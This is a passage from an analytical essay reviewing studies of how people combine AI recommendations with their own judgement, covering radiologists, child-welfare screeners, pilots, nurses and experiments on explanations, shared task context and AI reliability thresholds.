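Someone who correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray, which is a general form of correlation neglect.

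Suppose a radiologist estimates a 10% chance of an abnormality on an X-ray, while the AI's output, taken alone, implies 30%. About 15% of cases have the abnormality, so the AI's 30% looks like evidence for it. Combining the two estimates with the fitted weights raises the radiologist's figure to roughly 15%. But the AI may have reacted to a shadow that the radiologist had already examined and dismissed. If so, its 30% is no reason to reconsider. It may even be evidence against an abnormality, if the AI usually gives a much higher figure when one is present.

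Giving the AI too little weight would not have done harm by itself, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still improves. But correlation neglect can move people in the wrong direction. The researchers estimate that this happened in 22.5% of cases, where the AI's prediction raised the error by 0.042. In another 25.1%, radiologists moved the right way but no further than they should have, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, they moved the right way but were liable to go too far, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes raise the error by about 0.002 on average, close to the overall result.

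Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore help where they adjusted their assessments too little and make matters worse where they adjusted them in the wrong direction. These errors persisted even though the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray, shown them 50 examples of its output, and required them to pass a comprehension test.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would usually do better to send a case to either the AI or a radiologist working alone than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. In their calculations, the AI handles the cases it is confident about, and radiologists handle most of the others without its help. This conclusion depends on how the radiologists in the study used this particular AI, which is now old, and better training could change it.

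Every radiologist in the experiment saw the X-ray, so the experiment can't show the value of seeing the AI's input. It does show that sharing an AI's inputs can contribute to people's failure to benefit from its advice.

### When people and AIs make the same mistakes

When the operator and the AI have overlapping information, they tend to make overlapping errors. Their errors were uncorrelated when they had separate readings, but the correlation was 0.71 when the operator also had the AI's readings.

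This correlation limits how accurate any team can be. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 75% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 6% of cases, so a team that always knew which of them to believe would be right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong in 21% of cases, and the same team would be right only 79% of the time.

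Real teams don't always know whom to believe. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study rules that combine two partners' answers using only those answers and each partner's confidence. They derive a threshold for how correlated the partners' errors can be before no such rule can beat the better partner. In data from people and AI models sorting images into 16 categories, pairs below the threshold beat the better partner by an average of 4.2 percentage points, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which could be chance.

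The exact threshold is less reliable than the general pattern. The paper's formula applies when both partners are barely better than chance, and it then gives a threshold of about 0.5. For partners who are right 80% of the time, it gives 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1, although the paper's plain-language explanation puts the threshold at 0.8. Designers shouldn't use the exact threshold to decide whether a skilled operator can work with an accurate AI.

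The bounds also apply only to teams that pick or average existing answers. Shared context is meant to let an operator who disagrees with the AI go back to the storm map and work out who misread it, which uses more information than two answers and two levels of confidence. Seeing the AI's inputs may therefore raise the correlation between the operator's errors and the AI's, but also give the operator a way to resolve the disagreements that remain.

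Often the operator doesn't know how good the AI is, perhaps because it is new or the task is unusual. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when an operator in this position can be sure of benefiting from the AI's predictions. They assume that the operator knows how the AI's predictions relate to their own, but not how closely the AI's predictions track the truth. If the AI tracks the truth to at least some degree and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the operator's, the operator can safely use the difference between the AI's actual prediction and the one they would expect given their own estimate. They raise their estimate slightly if the actual prediction is higher than expected, and lower it slightly if it is lower.

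When the AI's errors are positively correlated with the person's, that surprise is hard to interpret. Suppose the AI's estimate is lower than expected. The true value may be low. But if the AI mostly repeats the person's errors, its low estimate may mean that the person has not overestimated by much, so the true value is higher than it would otherwise seem. Without knowing the AI's quality, the person can't tell whether to raise or lower their own estimate.

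A safe rule can still exist when the AI's estimates are positively correlated with the person's errors, but only if the AI is good enough or the person poor enough. If a fifth of the variation in the person's estimates is noise, the AI's covariance with the truth must be more than five times its covariance with the person's errors. If half is noise, it must be more than twice as large. So the more skilled the person is, the harder it is to guarantee a benefit from an AI that makes similar mistakes.

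Byun and Wilder then measured these correlations for GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. The correlation between its errors and those of human forecasters was 0.22 on the effects found in 43 social science survey experiments and 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions about future events. The 0.96 may partly reflect events that nobody could have foreseen. If a person and an AI both put the chance of an event at 60% and it doesn't happen, both are wrong in the same direction without sharing a particular blind spot.

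The researchers also tried prompts that told the model to look for what people had missed or to reason against the obvious answer. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. On the survey experiments, the contrarian prompt brought it to −0.34. That prompt made the model's predictions less accurate, but combining them with the human forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6%, more than with any other prompt on that task. The gain is small, but it illustrates that the most accurate model does not always improve human forecasts the most.

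### Child-welfare workers who know more than the tool

Hotline workers in child protection decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Callers tell them what has just happened, which a tool trained on official records has no data on. The workers can also look up the family's records, so they can see much of the data the tool uses.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool introduced in August 2016 turned hundreds of data items into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was in the top band, the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had corrupted some of the inputs. For example, database queries had wrongly returned zeros. As a result, the score workers saw sometimes differed from the score the tool should have produced.

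De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how workers respond to a tool's mistakes. They recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging because the workers were experienced, the decisions were real and the errors were not designed to be easy to spot. But most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and the errors were not randomly assigned.

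The study can't show which information alerted the workers, though it may have been the call or the family's records. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* credits the workers' access to correct information in the data systems. If that is right, the original records exposed the false zeros, and a screen showing only the tool's inputs would have repeated them. A designer who wants people to catch faulty data should therefore give them access to the original records as well as a view of the AI's inputs.

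A more recent study, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), measured what happened to the children. It was a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American county where teams of about five workers discuss each report. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a score for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. The score used only past child-welfare records that the workers could already open. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of decisions and were free to ignore it.

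Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower when teams had access to the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Teams with the score investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, rather than simply investigating more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that these teams did better than the score alone would have done. They had to calculate this because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a trial in which the algorithm decided by itself.

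This result is consistent with the readings example if overlap means information people have taken in, rather than information they can access. The workers had access to everything the tool used, so its advice would have been worthless if they had absorbed it all. But a worker with only minutes to decide may not have read every record. The tool condensed the family's history into one number, which gave the teams information they had access to but might not have absorbed.

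Access to the score may also have left workers more time for what only they knew. Grimon and Mills found that workers' discussion notes gave more attention to matters that complemented the score, such as family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. The benefits were concentrated in the more complex cases. This explanation fits the results, but the trial randomised access to the score and not what the workers knew, so it can't show how much the information only they had contributed.

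The difference in what people had already absorbed could also explain why the tool helped the child-protection teams while the AI's predictions did not help the radiologists. A radiologist has already studied the X-ray, so the prediction mostly repeats evidence the radiologist has used. However, the child-protection workers also decided in groups, used a different kind of model and faced a different task, any of which could explain part of the contrast.

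## Task context compared with explanations and other decision support

Task context, such as a storm map or a technician's report, gives the operator information about the world. To help people catch an AI's mistakes, designers more often try to explain the AI's answer. In 2024, Srivastava and Feigh compared context with explanations in the Mars landing task and found that both improved decisions by about the same amount. They also concluded that context reduces overreliance more than explanations do, but their data provide little support for this.

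### Four kinds of support for the same landings

In the study, 180 people each judged ten landings with an AI that was right on six and failed in particular weather. One group had only the trajectory charts and the AI's verdict. The other groups also had context, a one-sentence explanation, or both.

The explanation appeared with the AI's verdict, after participants had recorded an initial judgment. One told them that the heating looked risky and that the acceleration and landing charts looked particularly bad. The context came earlier in the trial:

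| Support | Before the initial judgment | Afterwards | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Charts | Verdict | about 70% |
| Context | Conditions, then charts | Verdict | about 80% |
| Explanation | Charts | Verdict with a reason | about 80% |
| Both | Conditions, then charts | Verdict with a reason | about 80% |

Accuracy differed between the groups (F = 8.8, p < 0.0001). People given task context, an explanation, or both were more accurate than people given neither, and these three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

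That does not show that context and explanations are equally good. Srivastava and Feigh don't report the size of each group. If each had 45 people, and accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Explanations could be several points better or worse than context, which matters when either adds only ten points to accuracy.

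The result also depends on how the researchers wrote the explanations. Each explanatory sentence cited two or three charts that supported the AI's verdict when the AI was right, and charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the verdict when it was wrong. For example, the AI might recommend a landing and cite the heating chart, even though the curve on that chart runs into the zone shaded as dangerous. A participant who checks the chart will see that it doesn't support the verdict, so the explanation helps expose the error. An ambiguous chart would help less and might make a wrong verdict look reasonable.

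A system in real use that misjudges a landing may well cite charts that seem to support its answer, making its explanations less useful than those in the experiment. The context groups also had an advantage, because they saw the AI's reading of the conditions, which was always correct. The experiment therefore compares a favourable version of context with what may be a favourable version of explanations.

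### The claim about overreliance

Srivastava and Feigh base their claim about overreliance on how often people changed their initial judgment to match the AI's verdict. People who had only an explanation did this slightly more often than people who had context, with or without an explanation. But the measure counts a change towards correct advice the same as a change towards wrong advice.

The explanation group also made its initial judgments without seeing the weather. If those judgments were less accurate than the context group's, as the case for context implies, the explanation group's extra changes would have corrected more errors than they caused, since both groups finished with about the same accuracy.

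Final agreement and accuracy give a better test. With two options and an AI that is right 60% of the time, the two figures together fix the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, a_i:

a_i = 0.5 + (Agreement − Accuracy) / 0.8

Two groups with the same agreement and accuracy must therefore have accepted wrong advice equally often. Srivastava and Feigh describe final agreement as equivalent for context and explanations, and they found no significant difference in accuracy. These results suggest that overreliance did not differ either, though chance variation could hide a small difference. Detecting one would require comparing the groups on the landings where the AI was wrong. Srivastava and Feigh plot those landings but don't test them separately. In the plot, acceptance of wrong advice falls towards 40% with either kind of support.

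The statistical evidence for the changes towards the AI is also weaker than reported. The table gives F(3,172) = 3.469 with p < 0.0001, but an F of that size implies a p of about 0.02. That is below the usual 5% threshold, but this is one of three outcomes tested the same way, and multiplying p by three to correct for that gives about 0.05. The test also compares all four groups at once, so it cannot show that explanations differ from context in particular.

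The paper also does not discuss the significant effect, noted earlier, that marking the charts had on accuracy. Marking requires neither weather data nor an explanation, so a designer would want to know whether it helped or hurt, and by how much.

A more basic problem is that the researchers did not randomise participants across all four groups. They reused the no-support and context data from their earlier experiments and added the two explanation groups later. Any difference between context and explanations, or between explanations and no support, could therefore reflect who signed up at the time. The comparison between explanations alone and explanations with context is safer, because the researchers collected data from both groups in the same round. In that comparison, adding context only slightly reduced changes towards the AI and did not significantly improve accuracy.

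The abstract repeats the claim that context helps people pinpoint where the AI errs, again with no measure to support it. Context appears to have done about as well as one simple kind of explanation. Randomising participants to all four groups at once, and reporting how often each group accepted wrong advice, would be an inexpensive test of whether context does better.

### What explanations add when people can see the inputs

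In many experiments on explanations, participants already have the same task information as the AI. These experiments test whether an explanation adds anything to shared context, but they don't test whether it can replace that context.

Bansal and colleagues ran the best-known of these in 2021, with 1,626 participants. The tasks were judging reviews of beers and books and answering questions from the law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw its answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

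Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT. They did not lower it on the book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided.

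The researchers also tried explaining the runner-up answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the uncertain AI, but they did not become more accurate. Participants' opinions of the AI's helpfulness were also a poor guide to accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI helpful when it came with expert-written explanations of this kind, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

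Language models can now write out an argument, which is a fuller explanation than highlighted words. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether written explanations change the result. In their first study, 27 people worked out the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone with 37.0% accuracy, again after seeing the AI's answer with 49.8%, and again after seeing an explanation with 48.8%. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

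A second study gave 100 people similar puzzles, with an AI that was right on six out of ten. People scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI, and none of the information added to the AI's answer made a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, people who read an explanation by a language model found the right answer in 16% of cases, compared with 38% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. The overall test for such differences narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and the two groups received answers from different models, which may have made different mistakes.

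On LSAT questions the result was very different. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each, again with an AI that was right on six:

| Support | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

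The language model's explanations helped people accept good advice and correct bad advice. Only people who saw these explanations scored above the AI's own 60%. The expert explanations were the ones Bansal and colleagues used in 2021. They were at most two sentences long, which may partly explain the earlier null result.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 20 people per group and four wrong answers per person. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected answers, and at least one is probably a mistake. But a gap of 24 points is hard to attribute to chance, and it shows that explanations can help a good deal even when people can see the whole question.

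A plausible reason for the contrast is that verbal explanations are easier to check for LSAT questions than for visual patterns. A reader can compare each step of an argument with the text of an LSAT question, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. Zhang cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues showing that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make the AI's answer easier to verify.

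Zhang's own experiment fits this account. In it, 200 people guessed someone's profession from a short biography, with or without an explanation based on features of the text. The explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in easy cases but became less effective as the cases got harder, and in the hardest cases they tended to increase it. Knowing which words influenced the AI doesn't help much if the reader doesn't know what those words imply about the person's profession.

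### When people can open the AI's evidence

The closest recent parallel to the Mars comparison comes from fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed eight claims with an AI whose verdicts were wrong half the time. Participants could click to open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group saw the verdict and a certainty figure, another also read why the AI had reached that verdict, and another read why it was certain or uncertain.

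| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 36% | 39% | 32% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. Explanations did affect how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of participants with one. Those who read less relied on the AI about as well as the others, so the explanations may have reduced their reading without improving their decisions.

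Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped. The alternative to using the AI's verdict was "do more research", which is easier than naming the right answer.

The researchers originally planned to ask whether each claim was true. In early trials, people asked this question often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to direct attention back to the AI. If the inputs are easy enough to judge, shared context may leave people with no need for the recommendation, a side effect that the Mars experiments would not reveal.

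### Pilots deciding where to divert

A designer can also offer continuous support instead of a recommendation. *Beyond Recommendations*, the study of pilots' diversions, divided the 32 pilots into four groups of eight and had them choose airports in a flight simulator. All the pilots had a map and a table of the surrounding airports showing the weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel.

One group had only these data. Another also received up to three recommended airports when an emergency occurred. A third group had continuous support, in which the system marked possible problems in yellow and red during both normal flight and the emergency but made no recommendations. The last group had continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

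Two of the three scenarios produced almost the same choices in every group. After an engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, and when a passenger had a heart attack, 31 chose Casablanca. In the remaining scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the system favoured Hanover. That looked sensible, but many other flights would also divert there, and the system had no data on traffic. The researchers counted a pilot as over-relying if the pilot chose Hanover without considering the traffic:

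| Support | Over-relied |
|---|---|
| Data only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The increase from data alone to recommendations was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.02). The researchers compared the other groups only with the data-only group and found no significant increase. With eight pilots per group and one AI error, the study is too small to show whether continuous support is safer than recommendations. A direct comparison of the two (6 out of 8 with 4 out of 8) gives a one-sided p of about 0.30.

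The clearer lesson, which applies to recommendations in general, is that a general warning about what the system leaves out may not be enough. The pilots were experts who saw the same data as the system, and the researchers had told them that it considered nothing outside the table. Six of the eight who received recommendations still overlooked the traffic. The two who thought of it had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. As with the damaged parachute, the AI's inputs did not show what was missing from them.

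Continuous support also introduced a bias, because a coloured warning goes partway from presenting data to making a recommendation. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, where seven of the eight pilots who had only the data chose to land. Pilots in the AI groups said the wet runway was not a problem but found the red hard to ignore, and one admitted to considering Hanover because of it.

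In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the system's main benefit was a quick overview of relevant information. Only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted its criteria. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Designers who show pilots the AI's inputs should therefore define them precisely, which may be more useful than explaining the algorithm.

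### Knowing the task and knowing the AI

In some workplaces, people decide whether to hand a case to the AI before they see its answer. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with 240 online participants. The task was to judge whether each of 12 people earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age, education, occupation and working hours. Participants chose which cases to delegate to the AI.

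Some participants saw bar charts of what the researchers call contextual information. One kind showed base rates, such as the share of people with a doctorate who earned more than $50,000. The other showed the AI's accuracy for people with each attribute. The base rates are general knowledge about the task, and the accuracy figures are a detailed track record of the AI. Neither is shared context, because everyone already saw the details of each case.

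The team's accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher when participants had only the base rates, and 2.5 points higher when they had only the AI's accuracy figures, than when they had neither. These gains were not significant. Having both raised accuracy by 7.2 points (p = 0.003), or nearly one more correct decision out of 12.

Increased delegation does not seem to explain all of the gains, although it could have helped because the AI was better at the task than the participants. Participants who saw only the AI's accuracy delegated the most, about 1.8 cases more than those who saw only the base rates, but they gained little. To choose well, people have to estimate their own chances of being right as well as the AI's. For example, someone who learns that the AI is correct for 80% of people with doctorates still has to know whether they would do better themselves.

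Even with both sets of charts, the teams did not achieve complementary performance, so participants would have done at least as well on average by delegating everything. They also made their choices without seeing the AI's answers, so they could not catch an error by noticing a surprising recommendation. The study nevertheless suggests that an operator with a storm map might benefit from knowing how often landings fail in storms of that size and how often the AI misjudges them, a possibility the Mars group did not test.

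### Choosing between inputs and explanations

Context is easier to provide than an explanation when the AI has a few inputs that people can read and interpret, as with a storm map and three satellites. Explaining a complex model can take a lot of computation. Srivastava and Feigh also point out that many explanation methods only approximate the model and can give quite different explanations after a small change in the input.

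The cost argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because a language model can write a fluent explanation cheaply. But the explanation may not give the real reason for the answer, and Cohen and colleagues warn that fluent, incorrect reasoning can hide errors.

Giving people the AI's task context also requires teaching them what the inputs mean, as the Mars researchers did with training videos. The approach stops working when there are too many inputs to read. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County used hundreds of data items, and a worker with a few minutes per call would get more from a short list of the ones that most affected the score.

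Explanations are worth including when people can check an argument more easily than they can produce one, as with the LSAT questions. They can also show how the AI used its inputs, which the inputs alone cannot. For example, suppose an AI recommends "abort" because of the heating but misses a storm over the landing site. The recommendation is right, so an operator who compares it with the storm map will find nothing wrong. With an explanation, the operator can see that the AI missed the storm and may be more careful on the next landing, when the heating is normal.

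This works best when people have both the inputs and the explanation. One of Warren and colleagues' participants wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic", and others judged the AI by whether its verdict matched the documents. In the Mars experiment, people with both did no better than people with one. That may be because the explanations mentioned only the trajectory charts and not the weather, so participants had no AI account of a storm to compare with the map.

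## How the benefit changes with the AI's reliability

A storm map can change how often an operator accepts the AI's correct recommendations (a_c) and how often the operator accepts its wrong ones (a_i). How much each change matters depends on the AI's reliability r, which sets how many recommendations of each kind the operator sees. With two options, subtracting the team's accuracy without the map from its accuracy with the map gives:

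Change in accuracy = r·Δa_c − (1 − r)·Δa_i

Here Δ means the value with context minus the value without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the map cuts acceptance of wrong recommendations from 60% to 40%. It also makes operators a little too cautious, so their acceptance of correct recommendations falls from 95% to 92%. The change in accuracy is then 0.20(1 − r) − 0.03r, or 0.20 − 0.23r. Over 1,000 landings, this works out as follows:

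| AI's reliability | Extra wrong recommendations rejected | Extra correct recommendations rejected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 18 | +6.2 points |
| 80% | 40 | 24 | +1.6 points |
| 87% | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | 27 | −0.7 points |
| 99% | 2 | 30 | −2.8 points |

Operators respond to the map the same way in every row. The benefit disappears because a better AI makes fewer errors for them to catch and gives more good advice for them to reject. Gains and losses cancel when r = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03), or about 0.87.

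There is a break-even point only because the map made people reject some good advice. If the map had instead raised agreement with correct advice (a_c) by 3 points, context would add 9.8 points of accuracy at 60% reliability, 4.7 at 90% and 3 at 100%. This agreement seemed to rise in phase 2 of the Mars experiments, but Srivastava and colleagues did not test the rise separately. With a highly reliable AI, whether context helps accuracy depends on the direction of this small change, which is hard to measure. If people differ by the 15 points assumed earlier, an experiment needs about 390 people per group to detect a change of 3 points.

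With more than two options, an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation may choose another wrong answer. If operators find the right answer only half the time after rejecting a wrong recommendation, the break-even point in the example falls from 0.87 to 0.77.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation costs k times as much as rejecting a correct one. The break-even point in the example becomes:

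r = 0.20k / (0.20k + 0.03)

If accepting a wrong recommendation is 10 times as bad as rejecting a correct one (k = 10), the map helps on balance until the AI is right 98.5% of the time. If rejecting a correct recommendation is five times as bad as accepting a wrong one (k = 0.2), the break-even point falls to 57%, and the map does slight harm even when the AI is right only 60% of the time. At 99% reliability, operators with the map reject about 15 more correct recommendations for each extra error they catch, so the map helps on balance only if k is above 15.

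In the landing task, k depends on which way the AI errs. An operator who accepts a wrong "go" loses the probe, while one who accepts a wrong "abort" loses a chance to land. Rejecting correct advice can also lead to either loss. A map that makes operators more cautious will mostly lead them to reject correct "go" recommendations, which does little harm if there is another chance to land the next day.

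### Two points on a curve

Context made no visible difference to final accuracy when the Mars AI was always right, and added about 10 points when it was right 60% of the time. A straight line between these results gives a gain of 2.5 points for an AI that is right 90% of the time. But the formula produces a straight line only if context changes a_c and a_i by the same amounts at every level of reliability. That may not hold, because people probably adapt to how reliable their AI is.

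The results at 100% reliability contain no information about Δa_i, because a perfect AI gives no wrong recommendations to accept. The experiments' evidence about catching errors therefore comes from only one level of reliability. With a 90% AI, context could prevent a large share of the remaining errors if operators study the map just as carefully, but it could prevent none if they stop looking, and any extra caution would then make the team's decisions worse. The results at the two tested levels are consistent with both possibilities.

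Most useful systems fall between those points, since few organisations would install an AI that is wrong four times in ten and none can count on a perfect one. Accuracy also becomes a poor measure of what context achieves as reliability rises. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, catching every error can improve accuracy by at most one percentage point. But if each error would destroy a probe, preventing those errors could be the whole reason for having a person in the loop. Researchers should therefore report a_i itself.

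Rare failures are hard to study with the usual design. If 100 people each judge ten landings with an AI that is 99% reliable, the experimenter can expect only ten failures in total. A better design would give groups different levels of reliability during a long run of landings and then show everyone the same wrong recommendation. Each person would judge that recommendation only once, so detecting a fall in acceptance from 60% to 40% would take about 97 people with the map and 97 without it at each reliability level, which is feasible online.

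### Where the 70% threshold comes from

The 70% threshold, which led to the use of a 60% reliable AI in the Mars experiments, comes from a 2007 meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how the threshold was calculated and repeats the analysis with different methods.

Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies that compared people using an imperfect automated aid with people using none. They scored each of 35 comparisons, usually as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if the difference was not significant. They fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% interval: 63% to 77%), below which an aid was more likely to worsen performance than improve it.

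In all of these studies, people could see the raw data, and the aid had no information that they lacked. The threshold therefore concerns whether an aid helps people who already have shared context. The Mars experiments tested whether context helps people who already have an AI, so the threshold does not directly apply to them. An aid that is right 80% of the time can still mislead people when it is wrong, even if it helps them overall, so the threshold is not the level at which poor automation begins to affect people, although Srivastava and colleagues describe it that way.

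Rein and colleagues kept nine of the original studies and added three. They replaced the significance scores with effect sizes, which do not depend on the number of participants. Their fitted line was d = 7.11r − 4.64, where d is the effect of the aid in standard deviations and r is its reliability as a proportion. The line crosses zero at 65% reliability, close to the earlier figure, but the 95% interval for that point runs from 39% to 72%. On this evidence, an aid that is 60% reliable could plausibly help or hurt.

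The evidence that a threshold exists at all comes from two of the 12 studies, the only ones that found any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks. Without them, the line would not cross zero within the range of the data. In both, the harm appeared on secondary tasks while participants were busy with something else. In the seven studies where participants had only one task, the estimated effect of the aid was positive in every comparison, even with an aid that was right 67% of the time. The Mars participants had one task and no time limit, so there is little reason to expect that a threshold from busy pilots applies to them.

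A reliability figure also depends on which cases the researchers count. Rein and colleagues assessed software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. It scored above 72% when they counted a large set of harmless encounters that it had correctly ignored, and below 39% when they counted none of them. The Mars AI was right on six of the ten chosen landings. If the researchers had added 30 clear-weather landings on which it was also right, its reliability would have been 90%, though it would still have failed in the same storms.

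*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Why rare failures can be harder to catch

A more reliable AI fails less often, but its operators may be less prepared when it does. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. As the National Academies committee quotes it, the more extensive, reliable and robust automation becomes, the less likely its operators are to know critical information and be able to take over.

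The committee also describes the "lumberjack effect", from a 2014 paper by Onnasch and colleagues. More automation improves performance when it works, but people come to depend on it and may perform worse when it fails. This is only indirect evidence about reliability, because it concerns the degree of automation, or how much of the task the machine does, rather than how often the machine is right. An AI that recommends a landing and an AI that lands the probe unless someone vetoes it could both be 90% reliable, but the second is more automated.

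A recent experiment supports the claim about degree of automation. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people handled simulated air traffic with more or less automated help, and those with less help were faster to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed. However, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found more cross-checking among people whose aid would act by itself, so a higher degree of automation does not always make people less careful.

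Even if the conundrum is real, a more reliable AI can still leave fewer errors uncaught. Suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 landings, and operators accept half of them. That leaves 50 uncaught errors. An AI that is right 99% of the time would make only 10, so at most 10 would go uncaught. An organisation would have reason to choose the less reliable AI only if the rarer failures did far more damage, for instance because operators had forgotten how to land a probe themselves.

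The conundrum could make shared context either more or less useful as the AI becomes more reliable. Operators without the map may accept nearly every error of an AI they have learned to trust, so the map could help them catch more. But they have to look at it, and the committee points out that greater transparency helps only once a person's attention is on the AI system, and that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and not salient. After 200 correct recommendations, an operator might click past the map without reading it. The Mars task required people in the context groups to judge the conditions every time, and ten landings were too few to show whether they would have stayed careful.

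### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

In a 2025 study at Ohio State University, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested how nurses responded to AI predictions that ranged from very accurate to badly misleading. According to Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. In a remote-monitoring scenario, each saw the demographics, vital signs and laboratory results of ten patients and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

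The study had four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations that highlighted relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants distinguished emergency from non-emergency patients 53–67% better than they did without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. For example, if participants working alone had rated their concern for emergency patients 3 points higher than for other patients, the best predictions would have widened that gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. The worst would have nearly closed the gap or reversed it, leaving participants up to 0.6 points more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

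Participants misjudged cases when the AI's prediction was misleading, even though they had access to the patient's data. Without AI, participants handled some of these cases easily, so the data were sufficient and they knew how to read them. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo says the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Annotations alone also helped or hurt depending on their quality, but had a weaker effect.

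Every participant saw the data, so the study cannot show how much worse they would have done without it. It does show that people can have the relevant data, be able to interpret it, and still follow a wrong prediction. The researchers' later analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that lack of effort was not the cause. The Mars participants had to judge the conditions before they saw a recommendation, whereas the nurses apparently saw the prediction while they read the chart. That difference in order could explain why context protected the Mars participants better, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

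The effect on average performance depends on how often the predictions mislead. To estimate this roughly, suppose every prediction is either as good as the best ones or as bad as the worst. With a gain of 60% from good predictions and a loss of 108% from bad ones, the midpoints of their ranges, the AI would break even if about 64% of its predictions were good. This is close to the 65% threshold in the aviation analysis, but probably by coincidence, since most real predictions fall between the extremes. The average would also hide the cases that matter most to a hospital. The researchers recommend testing teams separately with strong, mediocre and poor AI performance.

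The study included only 12 licensed nurses, so it is much stronger evidence about students than about experienced staff. Participants also rated their concern but did not treat anyone. A nurse who gives a deteriorating patient a low rating might still notice the problem at the next check.

### The same error rate, different errors

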